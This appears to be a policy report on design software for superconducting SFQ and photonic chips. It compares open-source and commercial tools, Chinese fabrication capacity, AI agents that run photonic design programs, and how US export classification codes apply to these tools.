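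IARPA responded with SuperTools, a five-year programme that began in September 2017, according to IARPA's *SuperTools* (2021). The agency wanted superconducting chips for signal processing and energy-efficient computing. It funded two teams, one led by Synopsys and the other, ColdFlux, led by the University of Southern California. ColdFlux's members included Stellenbosch University in South Africa, Yokohama National University in Japan and the Université Savoie Mont Blanc in France.

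The targets rose tenfold in each phase, from 100,000 junctions to 1 million and then 10 million. Schindler and Fourie say that IARPA later cut the final target to 1 million junctions and 100,000 gates. In November 2022, Holmes, an IARPA contractor, also gave 1 million junctions for circuit simulation, but still gave 1 million gates for logic design.

ColdFlux produced or improved tools for almost every design step, including the simulator JoSIM, the extraction program InductEx and a suite called qPALACE that synthesises, places and routes SFQ circuits. Assessing their own project in *Results from the coldflux superconductor integrated circuit design tool project*, Fourie, Jackman and colleagues (2023) say that only Synopsys' toolchain rivals the result.

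Synopsys adapted its existing tools for ordinary chips. It extended its circuit simulator, HSPICE, to handle SFQ circuits, and Hypres supplied a library of 20 standard cells for each of two SFQ variants. A designer describes the circuit in code, and Synopsys' Fusion Compiler converts it into SFQ gates, adds storage cells, arranges the cells in rows, builds the clock tree and routes the wires. Other Synopsys programs check the result. Much of the adaptation consists of scripts that control the ordinary software, and Meher and colleagues admit that its algorithms still do not suit superconducting circuits well.

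### Large simulations and small chips

The most impressive numbers from SuperTools come from circuits that nobody has made. JoSIM simulated a clock network with 3,670,017 junctions in about 95 minutes, using 65 gigabytes of memory, which a single server can provide. Holmes puts the limit of earlier circuit simulators at around 100 junctions. The run showed that JoSIM can simulate a very large circuit, but a clock network only copies pulses and sends them on. Designing a processor of that size would be much harder.

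Hypres and Synopsys produced a complete layout of a 128-bit circuit with 18 million junctions. The circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic operation of a neural network. Meher and colleagues state that they had not fabricated or tested any of the designs in this comparison.

The largest circuit could not be made as a single chip. Its layout measures 300 by 300 millimetres, and the industry roadmap that Holmes cites has factories using wafers 200 millimetres across until 2028. It would also run at only 0.2 gigahertz, slower than an ordinary processor, although speed is one of the main attractions of SFQ logic. The two-clock version, with 4.4 million junctions, would take up only about a third of a 200-millimetre wafer but would run no faster.

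D-Wave's Advantage quantum processor has 1,030,000 junctions in an area 8.4 millimetres square, and Holmes knew of no SuperTools product that D-Wave had used. Its 5,640 qubits form a repeating pattern, so its designers could work out a small part carefully and copy it. The chip is not a digital processor, but it shows that a team can reach a million junctions without the new tools if the design is regular enough.

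Working neural-network chips are far smaller. Chen, Yamauchi and colleagues describe an AQFP prototype with 2,236 junctions, made with a Japanese process (*Recent Progress on Neuromorphic Computing Using Adiabatic Josephson Devices*, 2024). In Shanghai, Wang, Yang and colleagues built and tested an SFQ network with 1,050 junctions (*Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing*, 2026).

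| Circuit | Junctions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hypres and Synopsys 128-bit multiplying circuit | 18,150,632 | Layout only |
| JoSIM clock network | 3,670,017 | Simulation only |
| Hypres 64-bit arithmetic unit | more than 90,000 | Digital simulation |
| D-Wave Advantage | 1,030,000 | Working quantum processor |
| Japanese AQFP neural processor | 2,236 | Fabricated prototype |
| Shanghai SFQ neural network | 1,050 | Working prototype |

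### Which tools a designer can obtain

Schindler and Fourie's survey, presented in December 2025, sorts the tools by function and availability. The table below combines their survey with Meher and colleagues' account of the Synopsys flow.

| Task | Tool | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | JoSIM | Open source, with a faster commercial version |
| Circuit simulation | WRspice | Open source |
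| Circuit simulation | PSCAN2 | Free |
| Circuit simulation | Synopsys HSPICE | Commercial |
| Inductance extraction | InductEx | Commercial |
| Inductance extraction | Synopsys StarRC | Commercial |
| Inductance extraction | Lmeter and 3D-MLSI | Free or academic, last updated in 2004 |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | qPALACE | Open source |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | Synopsys Fusion Compiler | Commercial |
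| Synthesis, placement and routing | Yokohama's AQFP flow | In-house |
| Physical verification | SPiRA | Academic |
| Physical verification | InductEx-LVS, Synopsys IC Validator, Cadence Assura | Commercial |

Circuit simulation would be almost impossible to restrict in practice. A group that has downloaded JoSIM or WRspice can keep using it and change the code. The commercial version of JoSIM is faster, but the free one handles circuits far larger than any existing SFQ processor.

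Inductance extraction tools have the fewest good substitutes. The extraction program InductEx comes from SUN Magnetics, a company that grew out of Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Hypres used InductEx alongside Synopsys' StarRC when preparing the cells for the Synopsys flow, so even the American commercial flow drew on a South African program. The free alternatives are more than 20 years old. An order to Synopsys alone would leave InductEx on the market, and the United States would need South Africa's help to restrict it unless US export rules covered it.

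Synthesis, placement and routing are harder to judge. The open-source qPALACE covers all three, but there is little public evidence of how well it works on large chips that have been fabricated. Yokohama National University runs its own flow for AQFP circuits with an established cell library, which shows that one university can maintain most of what it needs. Other researchers are still adapting ordinary tools. For example, *Generalizable Verilog Modeling Framework for Synchronous and Asynchronous Superconducting Pulse-Based Logic Gates* (2026) shows how to describe pulse-based gates in Verilog, a standard language for digital circuits.

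It is unclear whether Synopsys still sells its superconducting flow. Schindler and Fourie list the company's tools as commercial, and Synopsys still sells HSPICE, StarRC and Fusion Compiler because designers of ordinary chips depend on them. But IARPA's funding ended in 2022, and a new customer might not be able to buy the cell libraries, scripts and support that turn these products into an SFQ flow. Restricting the flow would have no effect if Synopsys has stopped offering those parts. If it still offers them, a ban on its mainstream tools would cover most of the flow anyway.

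### What Chinese groups use and have built

The Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the centre of Chinese work on SFQ logic. It has what Xie calls China's first dedicated factory for large superconducting circuits, with 1,500 square metres of clean room. SIMIT designs, makes and tests chips in-house, so its designers do not depend on a foreign foundry for a process design kit.

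The Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, also part of the academy, works on circuits and processor designs. One example is *Design of a finite impulse response filter for rapid single-flux-quantum signal processors* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2023). Two of its four authors had also contributed to *Superconducting single flux quantum (SFQ) technology for power-efficiency computing* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a review led by SIMIT. According to the review, the United States and Japan have always led the field, and China has "basic software and hardware platforms" for designing large SFQ circuits.

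The review cites three foreign programs: JoSIM, InductEx and JSIM, a simulator from 1989. The citations do not prove that the authors use these programs, but one would expect an SFQ group to use them, and two of the three are open source. The review also cites two mathematical papers on compressing the huge tables of numbers that arise in field calculations. InductEx-style extraction involves such calculations, so the authors may have been working on their own extraction program.

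SIMIT has also drawn on foreign experience. Masaaki Maezawa, who published an SFQ cell library in 2007, later co-wrote SIMIT's papers on its own fabrication process and cell library. Restricting software would not remove knowledge gained this way.

Wang and colleagues' network is the best recent example of what SIMIT can build. It has a four-by-four grid of artificial synapses, with a neuron at the foot of each column. A neuron emits a pulse after receiving a set number of pulses, between 1 and 10. A synapse turns one incoming pulse into as many as 20, and that number acts as its weight. Both settings depend on steady currents from outside the chip, so the network needs no digital memory for its weights.

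The team simulated the circuit in SPICE, the family of simulators that includes JoSIM, WRspice and HSPICE, and then made it at SIMIT. The network's 1,050 junctions took up about a third of the circuit area. Another 2,474 junctions served only to test the network at high speed. The chip correctly classified four-pixel images and a small, well-known set of flower measurements.

The paper's most striking claims, 97.48 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and a 144-fold advantage in energy efficiency over the best conventional neuromorphic chips, come from evaluating a larger network, such as one with 32 rows and 32 columns. A network of that size has 64 times as many synapses as the working chip and might need around 67,000 junctions. That would be well beyond the 10,000 that designers could manage before SuperTools, but the network's regular grid would make it much easier to lay out than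 a general-purpose processor.

Chinese groups have written more of their own software for qubits. In *EDA-Q*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) present a program that takes a design from the arrangement of the qubits to the finished layout. They also tested chips designed with it. By their own comparison, it covers more steps than Qiskit Metal, Keysight's product, or the Chinese programs from SpinQ and Origin Quantum. For detailed simulation, however, EDA-Q uses programs from COMSOL and from Ansys, which now belongs to Synopsys. The open-source program Palace could replace at least some of this software.

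The Chinese system described in *From GDSII to Wafer* handles the later steps, from rule checks to the files a factory needs. It uses gdstk, an open-source program for handling layout shapes, and keeps each factory's rules in a separate file so users can swap them without changing the software. China's qubit hardware has advanced too. In May 2026 Origin Quantum put a computer with a 180-qubit chip online and said it had developed the chip, control, support and operating systems independently, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese company launches 4th-generation superconducting quantum computer globally, marking new breakthrough* (2026). A company that can design such a chip has useful experience with junctions and low temperatures, but that experience helps much less with timing thousands of SFQ gates.

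### Software or fabrication

Fabrication probably limits Chinese SFQ work more than software does. *Development of Multi-Layer Fabrication Process for SFQ Large Scale Integrated Digital Circuits* (2020) describes SIMIT's earlier process, which had three layers of niobium. *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a new process with seven layers and junctions as small as 500 nanometres. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020), which made chips for SuperTools, offered eight layers and 700-nanometre junctions.

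SIMIT had nearly caught up on those two measures, but its wires were still much wider, at least 1,000 nanometres in most layers compared with 350 at Lincoln Laboratory. Wide wires take up space and force junctions apart. Ying and colleagues had tested only a few small circuits in the new process, and only at low speeds. Wang and colleagues published their network in 2026 and appear to have made it in a variant of the older process, which suggests that the new one was not yet the obvious choice for a demanding chip.

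Consistent fabrication matters as much as size. When Meher and colleagues varied component values at random by about 2 percent in one simulation, 95 percent of the copies of a storage cell worked. If cells failed independently at that rate, fewer than 1 percent of chips with 100 cells would work. A factory has to keep variation well below 2 percent before a designer can put thousands of cells on a chip. Wang and colleagues warn that uneven fabrication can shift the weights in their network and make it less accurate.

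Power supply is another obstacle for everyone. If each junction needs about 0.1 milliamps, a million junctions need 100 amps, and a current that large creates magnetic fields that can disturb the circuit. Engineers can divide the chip into blocks and pass the same current through them in series, but then every block must draw the same amount.

Memory is just as hard. Even with two clocks, a design made with the Hypres and Synopsys software needed 271,324 junctions and a chip 17 millimetres square to store at most one kilobyte. Better placement might shrink the design somewhat, but not enough to match ordinary memory chips, which hold billions of bytes.

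The strongest evidence that software matters comes from Schindler and Fourie, who say that manual design limited circuits to around 10,000 junctions. They sell design software, but IARPA reached a similar view after its first programme and spent five years acting on it. Poor software also still wastes space. The D-Wave chip has about 70 times as many junctions per square centimetre as the 18-million-junction layout, and Holmes attributes the low density of digital circuits to automatic placement and routing, large features and too few wiring layers.

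These problems affect large, irregular processors, and Synopsys' own customers have not solved them either. SIMIT's working network is about a tenth of the size at which Schindler and Fourie say manual design became a barrier. Larger Chinese chips may well exist, but losing access to Synopsys would do little harm to a group working at this scale with open-source simulators and its own factory. Losing InductEx would hurt more, because every new cell needs an accurate inductance. An installed copy would keep working for as long as its licence allowed, however.

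Software could become the tighter limit if SIMIT learned to make reliable chips with 100,000 junctions or more. Its designers would then need automatic synthesis and path balancing for anything less regular than a grid of synapses. They could start from qPALACE or Yosys, and the SuperFlow paper already describes how to adapt Yosys to superconducting logic.

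## How far open-source photonic tools and AI-written code replace commercial ones

Photonic designers can download free programs for every main step of their work. If commercial tools were banned, they would have to decide which of those programs they could rely on and what they would still need from a foundry or a commercial supplier.

### Free, open and independent

A supplier can still control a program it gives away. Flexcompute, the American company that makes the Tidy3D simulator, offers a free Community Edition of PhotonForge, its software for designing whole photonic chips. Flexcompute does not publish the source code and could stop serving a country at any time.

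Open-source software is much harder to withdraw than commercial software. Anyone with a copy can keep using it, change it and pass it on, whatever the original developers or their governments later decide. A company building a rival product can put code under the MIT licence into a closed commercial program, but if it distributes a modified version of code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), it must also provide that version's source code.

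An open program may still depend on one country's suppliers. The open-source simulator FDTDX comes from Leibniz University Hannover in Germany, but it runs on JAX, a numerical library from Google, and its installation options are for Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. JAX is also open source, so the dependence that matters is on the chips. The United States already restricts sales of the best ones to China, but a photonic designer does not need many of them. *Photonics-GCCE* (2026) reports running all its simulations, and the AI agents directing them, on one workstation with a single Nvidia card.

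### Open programs for simulating components

Meep, which uses the finite-difference time-domain (FDTD) method, began as graduate research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearly 20 years ago. The US National Science Foundation helped fund it, and volunteers and researchers now maintain it on GitHub. According to Meep's *FAQ*, more than 2,500 published works have used it. Users can ask for help in an online forum, but nobody is obliged to answer. Development has slowed to something close to maintenance, and version 1.32.0 consisted mostly of bug fixes, according to NewReleases' *github NanoComp/meep v1.32.0*.

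Meep's main weakness is speed. It cannot run on graphics processors (GPUs), and its developers say that changing this would take substantial effort. It also uses cells of the same size everywhere, whereas Lumerical can use small cells in the silicon and larger ones in the surrounding glass. Memory is less of a problem. Meep needs at least 96 bytes per cell, so a component with 75 million cells would need about 7 gigabytes, which an ordinary workstation has.

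FDTDX runs on GPUs, but it handles fewer materials. Mahlau, Schubert and colleagues (2026) explain in *FDTDX* that, at publication, the software could simulate only materials whose refractive index doesn't change with wavelength or brightness. It also only partly supported materials that absorb light. These limits matter little for a silicon waveguide over a narrow range of wavelengths, but they do matter for metal contacts and light detectors. The Hannover group was still releasing new versions in October 2026.

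Open projects can also be abandoned. Mahlau and colleagues name two other open GPU solvers, Khronos and FDTD-Z, that nobody maintains any more. The developers of FDTD-Z published it under the name SPINS Photonics, which now sells a GPU simulation service. Anyone can still use the old code, but they would have to fix its faults themselves.

The open solvers are weakest on components that combine light with electricity. A typical silicon modulator changes a waveguide's refractive index by moving electric charges in and out of it, so the designer has to work out where the charges go at each voltage before simulating the light. Meep is inefficient at this kind of problem, and its developers recommend other programs for it. DEVSIM, an open-source semiconductor simulator, can calculate the charges, but the designer then has to combine its results with those of the optical solver. Lasers are harder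 still. Meep can simulate a laser powered by light, but the lasers in data-centre links run on electric current, so the designer also has to model charge flow and heat.

Tidy3D is a commercial tool, though it can look open because Flexcompute publishes the code of its Python interface. The solver runs only on Flexcompute's servers, and customers upload their designs and pay for each simulation. If the United States ordered Flexcompute to stop serving China, access could end the same day, whereas an installed copy of Lumerical would keep working until its licence ran out. A Chinese designer who had switched from Lumerical to Tidy3D for its speed would therefore be easier to cut off.

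### Speed and accuracy

*A flexible framework for large-scale FDTD simulations*, by FDTDX's developers, compares FDTDX's speed with that of other solvers. The developers simulated 200 femtoseconds of light in a silicon coupler, in a 6 × 4 × 1.5 micrometre volume, on progressively finer grids.

| Cell size | Number of cells | Meep | FDTDX | Tidy3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nm | 2.3 million | 32 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
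| 20 nm | 4.5 million | 1 min 25 s | 9.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 10 nm | 36 million | 21 min 20 s | 1 min 50 s | 1 min 47 s |
| 5 nm | 288 million | 4 h 36 min | 26 min 8 s | 3 min 35 s |
| 2.5 nm | 2.3 billion | Not enough memory | 7 h 5 min | 14 min 26 s |

The simulators ran on very unequal hardware. Meep used 16 processor cores, FDTDX used one Nvidia H100 GPU (four for the finest grid), and Flexcompute does not disclose what Tidy3D runs on. The team gave no error figures for this test and did not time Lumerical.

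Lumerical can still be roughly compared with Meep by multiplying cells by time steps and dividing by the run time. This gives about 0.3 billion cell updates a second for Meep and about 0.4 billion for the 81-minute Lumerical run that Liu and Poon timed on a 24-core workstation. Per core, the two programs are about equally fast, although the components and processors differed. Lumerical still has an advantage because it can use GPUs and its variable cell size gives the same detail with fewer cells.

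Meep's slowness is only a nuisance for a single simulation of a small component, but it matters much more in inverse design. On the 20-nanometre grid, a hundred rounds of two simulations each would take almost five hours in Meep and about 12 minutes in Tidy3D.

Better programming can close much of this gap. On the larger grids, FDTDX performed between 3 and 4 billion cell updates a second on its H100. Park and Park (2026), two physicists at Chungnam National University in South Korea, have written a solver, TorchFDTD, that performs about 32 billion on one Nvidia H200, a somewhat faster GPU. They explain in *Inverse design of large-scale freeform meta-optics by breaking the memory wall* that a straightforward version of the program read and wrote memory at only 6.4 percent of the GPU's maximum rate. They raised this to 56 percent by combining many small operations so that the program reads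 each field value once per step.

They also greatly reduced the memory that inverse design needs. To work out how to improve a shape, the software runs the simulation forwards and then works back through it. The simplest method stores the light field at every step, which would take 3.9 terabytes for one block of 135 million cells. Because Maxwell's equations also work backwards in time, TorchFDTD can recalculate the earlier fields from the later ones and store only what crosses the boundaries. The same block then fits into 37 gigabytes. FDTDX uses a similar method but would have needed about 160 gigabytes, more than the GPU had.

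Park and Park used their solver to design a lens and two holograms, each a single patterned layer 100 to 200 micrometres across. Their results matched Tidy3D's to within 1.6 percent. An earlier test in *Quantized Inverse Design for Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2024) found that the Hannover group's solver and Meep differed by 2.1 percent in the field they computed for a randomly shaped transparent object. Lumerical and Tidy3D differed by up to 4.6 percent in Liu and Poon's coupler test. The devices and measures of error differ too much to rank the solvers, but university solvers seem to agree with established ones about as well as the two commercial products agree with each other. For components that only guide or split light, a ban on commercial solvers would slow designers down but reduce accuracy only slightly.

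### Circuits, layouts and checks

SAX and Simphony simulate photonic circuits by combining tables of S-parameters, as commercial circuit simulators do. SAX runs on JAX, which can calculate how the output changes with each design setting, so a designer can optimise a whole circuit automatically. Neither program can fully replace commercial simulators when timing matters, because a fixed table cannot describe a laser whose output depends on what happened a moment earlier, or a modulator that distorts a fast electrical signal.

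Designers of mixed electronic and photonic chips could use ngspice, a free electrical simulator. It can run component models written in the Verilog-A language after the open-source compiler OpenVAF has processed them. Designers could then stop relying on Lumerical without coming to rely on Cadence's Spectre instead. The Competition and Markets Authority reports that designers can get photonic Verilog-A models from leading foundries, write their own, or buy them from suppliers such as Lumerical. But a foundry may encrypt its models for a particular commercial simulator, and ngspice could not read those.

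Open-source software is strongest in layout. GDSFactory lets a designer describe a photonic chip in Python and produces the file that goes to the foundry. It has more than 4 million downloads and over 116 contributors. It gets much of its speed from KLayout, an open-source program for viewing, editing and verifying layouts. SiEPIC-Tools adds functions to KLayout for photonic designers, including a check for waveguides that do not quite meet.

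| Program | Main use | Main developers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meep | Device simulation | Volunteers and researchers, originally at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | GPL |
| FDTDX | Device simulation | Leibniz University Hannover | Open source, commercial use allowed |
| SAX | Circuit simulation | Floris Laporte and contributors | Apache |
| Simphony | Circuit simulation | Brigham Young University | MIT |
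| GDSFactory | Layout | DoplayDo and contributors | MIT |
| KLayout | Layout and physical verification | Matthias Köfferlein and contributors | GPL |
| SiEPIC-Tools | Photonic layout and checks | University of British Columbia | MIT |

Companies already send foundries chip layouts made in open-source software. Google, Intel and the photonic quantum computing company PsiQuantum have used one such tool, GDSFactory, according to eeNews Europe's *OpenLight in open source photonics tool deal*. GDSFactory's creator, Joaquin Matres, has used it since 2017 for every chip design he has sent for manufacture, including at Google. Alex Sludds of MIT used it to lay out, in a few days, a design that filled the largest area a foundry can print at once.

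These endorsements come from GDSFactory's own page, give no measurements of the finished chips, and are mostly about layout. An engineer at the photonics company Freedom Photonics praised how GDSFactory works with both open and commercial simulators, so a chip with an open-source layout may well have relied on Lumerical for its components. Better evidence comes from teaching at the University of British Columbia, where students have designed interferometers with KLayout and SiEPIC-Tools. The university has had these circuits made and measured, though they are far simpler than a data-centre link.

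Anyone can install GDSFactory without registering, so download counts are a poor measure of its use in China. *From GDSII to Wafer* used gdstk, which shows that Chinese engineers are willing to build on open layout code.

### What foundries keep confidential

A designer with a complete set of open programs still needs a foundry's process design kit (PDK). In 2024 GDSFactory listed PDKs from 11 foundries and research centres that required a confidentiality agreement, including GlobalFoundries, Tower and imec. None of the 11 was Chinese. At the time, GDSFactory's developers told users to ask their foundry for access. They now also require a subscription to GDSFactory+, the paid version.

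The open layout program has therefore become the free part of a commercial product, GDSFactory+. GDSFactory (2025) advertises more than 26 supported PDKs for it in a brochure that the Israeli foundry Tower hosts on its website. The photonics company OpenLight also offers its PDK for one of Tower's processes through GDSFactory+. Foundries are evidently willing to support a newcomer, but they do so through a company that can sign agreements and control who sees the data. A government could restrict that company much as it could restrict Synopsys.

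Some PDKs need no confidentiality agreement. GDSFactory lists four for photonics:

- Cornerstone, from a British foundry for prototypes, covers several silicon and silicon nitride processes.
- SiEPIC EBeam, from the University of British Columbia, covers silicon circuits that an electron beam draws one at a time. It suits teaching and research.
- VTT's PDK, from a Finnish research centre, covers circuits in silicon about 3 micrometres thick, far thicker than in most silicon photonics.
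- Luxtelligence's PDK, from a Swiss company, covers lithium niobate, a material that makes very fast modulators.

Luceda Photonics' *Ecosystem Partners* describes Cornerstone as a prototyping foundry. None of the four PDKs comes from the large contract foundries that make optical links for data centres in volume. The PDKs are enough to train engineers and test new ideas. A group in a restricted country could also use them to develop and test its software, but it could not learn from them how a waveguide made by Tower or TSMC behaves.

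Foundries could choose to publish more. GlobalFoundries and SkyWater have already opened PDKs for older electronic processes, at 180 and 130 nanometres respectively. A photonic foundry has more to lose by doing this, because few companies have good processes and the measurements in a PDK reveal much of what makes one process better than another.

The open-source tool KLayout can check a design against any rule script, but the foundry has to write or approve the script. A software company told the Competition and Markets Authority that customers pay for simulation because a failed photonic chip wastes so much time and money. Checking is worth paying for for the same reason.

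Open-source licences disclaim all responsibility for errors. Commercial suppliers usually limit their liability too, so few of their customers could expect compensation for a failed chip. These customers pay mainly for an engineer who has to respond when something goes wrong shortly before a manufacturing deadline.

### AI agents that operate the tools

Adopting a new design tool is hard partly because engineers have to learn it. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, make this easier. GDSFactory already publishes its documentation in a form meant for them, and *PICopilot* (2026) describes agents that write the scripts photonic designers would otherwise write by hand. A company that lost access to Lumerical could have an agent translate its old scripts for Meep.

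In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*, Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 102 written descriptions of photonic designs and asked for finished layouts. The best models succeeded on up to 91 percent of single components, but on circuits of up to 15 components they produced at least one correct design in five attempts only about 57 percent of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since.

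Newer systems also check and improve their own designs. *PICasso* (2026) turns written requests into layouts, checks them against design rules and simulates the circuits with SAX. Across 36 design tasks, its improvements reduced the average loss from 4.98 to 3.25 decibels, which means the circuits passed almost half of the light instead of roughly a third.

The most ambitious demonstration so far comes from Flexcompute. In *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 access to Tidy3D and PhotonForge, along with a goal, constraints and a file for notes. The agent proposed changes, checked and simulated each one, and kept only those that improved the result. With a limit of 50 attempts, it reduced the light lost in a tight waveguide bend from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. It also found a valid way to connect 32 electrical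 contacts in under two and a half minutes, which usually takes a Flexcompute engineer two to three hours.

A complete silicon modulator was harder. The agent set up the whole simulation from a published paper, and its calculation of the junction's capacitance was within 4 to 11 percent of the paper's formula. But it calculated the electrode's impedance as about 15 ohms, while the paper gave 48. The agent identified the two main causes itself. An engineer then rebuilt that part of the simulation, fixing both and making three further changes the agent had not thought of. Starting from the corrected version, an agent produced nine new modulator designs without further help.

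Nobody has reported making any of these designs, and manufacture could be a problem. In a related study of a ring-shaped modulator, Kharel and colleagues represented the implanted impurities that control the silicon's conductivity as rectangular boxes. In a real factory the impurities spread out, so the paper suggests adding a simulation of the manufacturing process.

The agent also relied on fast simulations. An agent could operate Meep in much the same way, since Meep also accepts Python commands, but would make far fewer attempts in a day. AI agents may therefore make access to a fast solver more valuable, at least until someone uses them to write a good replacement.

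### Rebuilding a solver with AI

AI coding agents can now translate a large program from one programming language to another in days or weeks, with one engineer supervising. Lumerical's source code is secret, so an agent could not translate it this way. But an FDTD solver is an unusually good candidate for AI-written code. The equations have been public for decades, and Optics & Photonics News' *GPU accelerated photonic simulations* calls the method "relatively simple to implement". An agent could also build on Meep or FDTDX.

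An agent can also find many of its own mistakes. Liu and Poon took all six of their test components from GDSFactory's free example PDK and published their scripts and results, so an agent could simulate the same components and look for disagreements. Meep's developers recommend doubling the resolution and checking that the answer stays the same. This check needs no outside reference. A company with a few months left on its Lumerical licence could use that time to produce hundreds more test cases, though its contract might forbid this.

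Small teams, such as the two-person team of Park and Park, can write useful solvers even without much help. *Inverse design of poles and zeros* (2026) describes two- and three-dimensional solvers that its team wrote with standard Python libraries. The team then checked its designs in Tidy3D, which suggests that it did not want to rely on a new solver alone. If a ban cut off access to Tidy3D, designers could use Meep for these checks instead.

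AI can also replace part of the calculation. *Democratizing Electronic-Photonic AI Systems* (2026) presents open-source design tools that include a neural network trained to predict the light field in a component. The network is 100 to 200 times faster than a conventional solver, but it needs training data from conventional simulations. The team also used a conventional solver to check a bend that the network had helped design. A group without Lumerical could generate the training data with an open solver.

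The main reason to doubt that AI will quickly replace commercial tools is the need for measurements. An AI agent can quickly fit a compact model to measurements, but it cannot work out from Maxwell's equations what a particular factory produces. Test chips also take time. The Singaporean foundry CompoundTek offers shared production runs in under two months, which Luceda Photonics lists as a fast turnaround. At that pace, three rounds of test chips could take up to half a year, however quickly the software was finished.

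Foundries would also need time to trust a replacement checker. Suppose a company has an agent translate a foundry's rules for Siemens' Calibre into a KLayout script. The foundry can run both checkers on its past designs and compare the errors, and an agent could do most of that work. The foundry would still have to decide whether the new checker was reliable enough to risk a customer's chip on. A Chinese foundry whose customers had lost Calibre would have far more reason to decide quickly than a foundry outside China.

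AI therefore weakens some barriers more than others. A capable company could start using Meep within days of a ban, and AI agents might write it a fast solver for simple components within a few months. GDSFactory's MIT licence would let the company build the code into its own layout product. Design tools for modulators and lasers would take longer to replace, because their models depend on measurements from the factory that will make the devices. If that factory is in China, a restriction on design software would not stop it from supplying those measurements.

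## Which export rules reach these tools

American export rules place few restrictions on most photonic design software but are much stricter on software written specially for superconducting logic. Lumerical, the leading photonic simulator, appears to have the least restrictive classification, so most Chinese customers can buy it without a licence. A program made only for designing SFQ chips probably needs a licence, unless it has been published.

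### How the United States classifies software

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products with American inputs, according to ESD Alliance (2026), the EDA industry's trade association. An exporter first looks for an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that describes the product. In the code 3D991, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. Each code has reasons for control, and a chart shows which reasons require a licence for which countries. Exports to China need a licence if the reason is national security, but usually not if the only reason is anti-terrorism. Products that no code describes are called EAR99.

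The codes below come from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text, as it stood in August 2026.

| Code | Software it covers | Licence for an ordinary civilian customer in China |
|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors | Yes |
| 3D001 | Software for certain listed electronics, including SFQ circuits | Yes, for SFQ circuits |
| 3D992 | Some software for combining several chips in one package | Yes |
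| 3D901 and 4D906 | Software for qubit chips and some of the equipment around them | Yes |
| 4D001 | Software for optical computers, among others | Yes |
| 3D991 | Most other chip-design software | Usually not |
| EAR99 | Software that no code describes | Usually not |

Many of these codes cover only software "specially designed" for a listed product. Broadly, a program falls outside the legal definition of that term if its maker developed it for both listed and unlisted products.

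Export code 3D006 has little to do with photonic or superconducting chips. It covers software for chips with gate-all-around transistors, specifically software that turns a description of a digital circuit into a layout or that optimises power or timing. Waveguides and Josephson junctions contain no transistors. A photonic designer would need to consider 3D006 only when designing an advanced electronic chip to work alongside the optical one.

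The list has a separate entry for digital circuits with superconducting gates. It covers them if the delay of a gate multiplied by its power, which is roughly the energy of one operation, is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A Josephson junction uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each time it switches, so even a gate that switched 50 junctions would use about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a thousandth of the limit. Practically every SFQ chip therefore meets this definition, and 3D001 covers software specially designed to develop one. The cell libraries and scripts that adapt Synopsys' ordinary tools to SFQ logic would probably need a licence for China, but the ordinary tools probably would not unless they fell under another code.

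The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, added several codes for quantum technology. One, 4D906, covers software specially designed or modified to develop qubit chips for quantum computers above certain thresholds. The lowest threshold is 34 qubits with an error rate of at most 0.01 percent in two-qubit operations, and the error limit rises with the number of qubits. The code includes superconducting and photonic qubits but excludes annealing machines such as D-Wave's. Another code, 3D901, covers software for the very low-noise amplifiers that read out qubits. A layout program made for qubits could fall under 4D906, but a general simulator would not merely because a qubit designer used it.

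None of the export control codes for quantum software covers SFQ logic, but the list does control some of the refrigerators that SFQ chips need, including pulse-tube coolers that can remove at least 1.5 watts of heat at 4.2 kelvin.

Two other codes could apply to photonic tools in special cases. Software specially designed or modified for "optical computers" needs a licence under 4D001, but the definition of that term requires logic elements built from directly coupled optical devices. It is unclear whether a mesh of interferometers that multiplies matrices counts as logic. Software for combining chips in one package needs a licence under 3D992 if it can both plan the arrangement and design or simulate the chips and package together. A program for placing an optical chip beside a processor might do both. Siemens' *Export Control Classification of Software products* puts the company's product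 for such packages, Innovator 3D IC, under 3D991, so Siemens apparently reads the stricter 3D992 narrowly.

An optical accelerator is also unlikely to count as a restricted AI chip. An AI chip's score under the list is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits. A 64-by-64 optical mesh running at 10 gigahertz would perform about 41 trillion of these operations a second and, at 8 bits, score about 655. The lowest threshold is 1,600, and it applies only to chips with "digital processing units".

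Export rules are less strict for PDKs than for the rest of a foundry's technical information. PDKs are exempt from the main controls on chip technology unless their libraries implement functions of certain listed electronics. A PDK for SFQ circuits would lose the exemption, as would a photonic PDK that included certain fast modulators for analogue signals, such as one that works at 20 gigahertz, passes at least half the light and needs less than 3.3 volts to shift the light's phase by half a cycle. Most photonic PDKs for digital data links probably keep the exemption, so the rules are least strict for the part of photonic design that is hardest to replace.

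### The codes that suppliers publish

Suppliers usually classify their own products. They can ask BIS for a ruling, and BIS can disagree with a company that has not asked.

| Tool | Current owner | Published US code |
|---|---|---|
| Lumerical | Synopsys | EAR99, by default |
| RSoft | Keysight | None found |
| OptoCompiler | Synopsys | None found |
| Virtuoso | Cadence | None found for the product, but probably 3D991 |
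| L-Edit | Siemens | 3D991, as part of the Tanner family |
| Calibre | Siemens | 3D991 |
| InductEx | SUN Magnetics | None found |

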